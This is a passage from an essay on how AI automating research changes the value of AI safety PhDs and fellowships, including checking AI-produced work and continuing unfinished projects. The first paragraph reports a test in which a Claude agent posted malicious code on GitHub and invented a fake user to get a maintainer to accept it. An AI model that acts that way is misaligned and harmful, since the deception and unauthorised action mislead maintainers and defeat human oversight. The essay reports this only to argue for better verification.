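Checking will matter more in some fields than in others. Mathematicians can use a computer to verify a formal proof without trusting the AI that wrote it. There is no equivalent way to verify a claim that a model will behave safely in situations nobody has tested. The checker may also have to look for deception. Field reported that Christiano described a UK AI Security Institute test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, then created a fake user to persuade the code's maintainer to accept it. Someone who read only that discussion could have concluded that two independent people supported the change.

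These are mostly the skills of a research lead, which favours doing a PhD. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave did not think most people in the field needed one. He advised anyone who wanted to become a strong contributor to experiments to join a great team as a research engineer and learn to execute. AI is now taking over a lot of that execution, so the roles for which Gleave thought a PhD unnecessary may shrink first.

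It is less clear that students will still acquire good judgement if AI does the routine work. People often learn to spot suspicious results by producing many bad ones themselves. But a student with AI help could run a PhD's worth of experiments in one year, and see far more ideas succeed or fail. Universities could test this by planting errors in a paper and checking whether students who trained with AI find them as well as students who trained without it.

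Judgement may not stay scarce for long either. Lifland and colleagues model "research taste", roughly the ability to choose worthwhile experiments. In the runs that best fit METR's figures, AI typically matched the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. This is an inference from a model that had just failed to predict the speed-up, but if it is right, a student who started a PhD to learn research taste would be competing with AI before finishing the first year.

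People's ability to check AI's work also has a limit. Hinton compared a person supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising an adult. Trained researchers can delay reaching that limit by using better tests and having one AI system check another, but a PhD will not make them as intelligent as such a system.

### Whether AI could finish what a student starts

An unfinished PhD project has been hard to use because usually only the student knows enough to complete it. But an AI system that worked ten times as fast as a person could complete the last three years of a project in under four months, so a fellow who ran out of time after two years would not have wasted them.

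But the same system could have done those first two years in about ten weeks. The student's head start is worth only the time AI would need to catch up, so it shrinks as AI gets faster. Ten weeks could still be valuable if AI companies were automating their research and had only months to make it safe, but would hardly matter if they had more time.

Some early work would keep more of its value. AI cannot use past data that nobody collected, such as records of how people's reliance on a chatbot changed over several years. A clear statement of an unsolved problem can direct a lot of later work, whether people or AI systems do it. The research agenda that Anwar led could be useful in this way.

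Methods for checking research done by AI are especially valuable early, because people need them before they can rely on that research. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and Patel summarises the hope as AI systems solving the problem themselves during a period of very rapid progress. Christiano expects better ways of grading AI's work to help for the next few generations of models. A PhD student could contribute to this work within a year or two, for example by building sets of safety problems with known answers and mixing them into an AI's tasks to measure how often its answers are wrong.

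FLI could, at almost no cost, make its fellows' unfinished work easier for others to continue. Besides collecting yearly progress reports, it could ask fellows to publish their code, data and a short account of what they tried that did not work. Researchers seldom write up failed experiments, so another student or an AI system might otherwise spend months repeating them.
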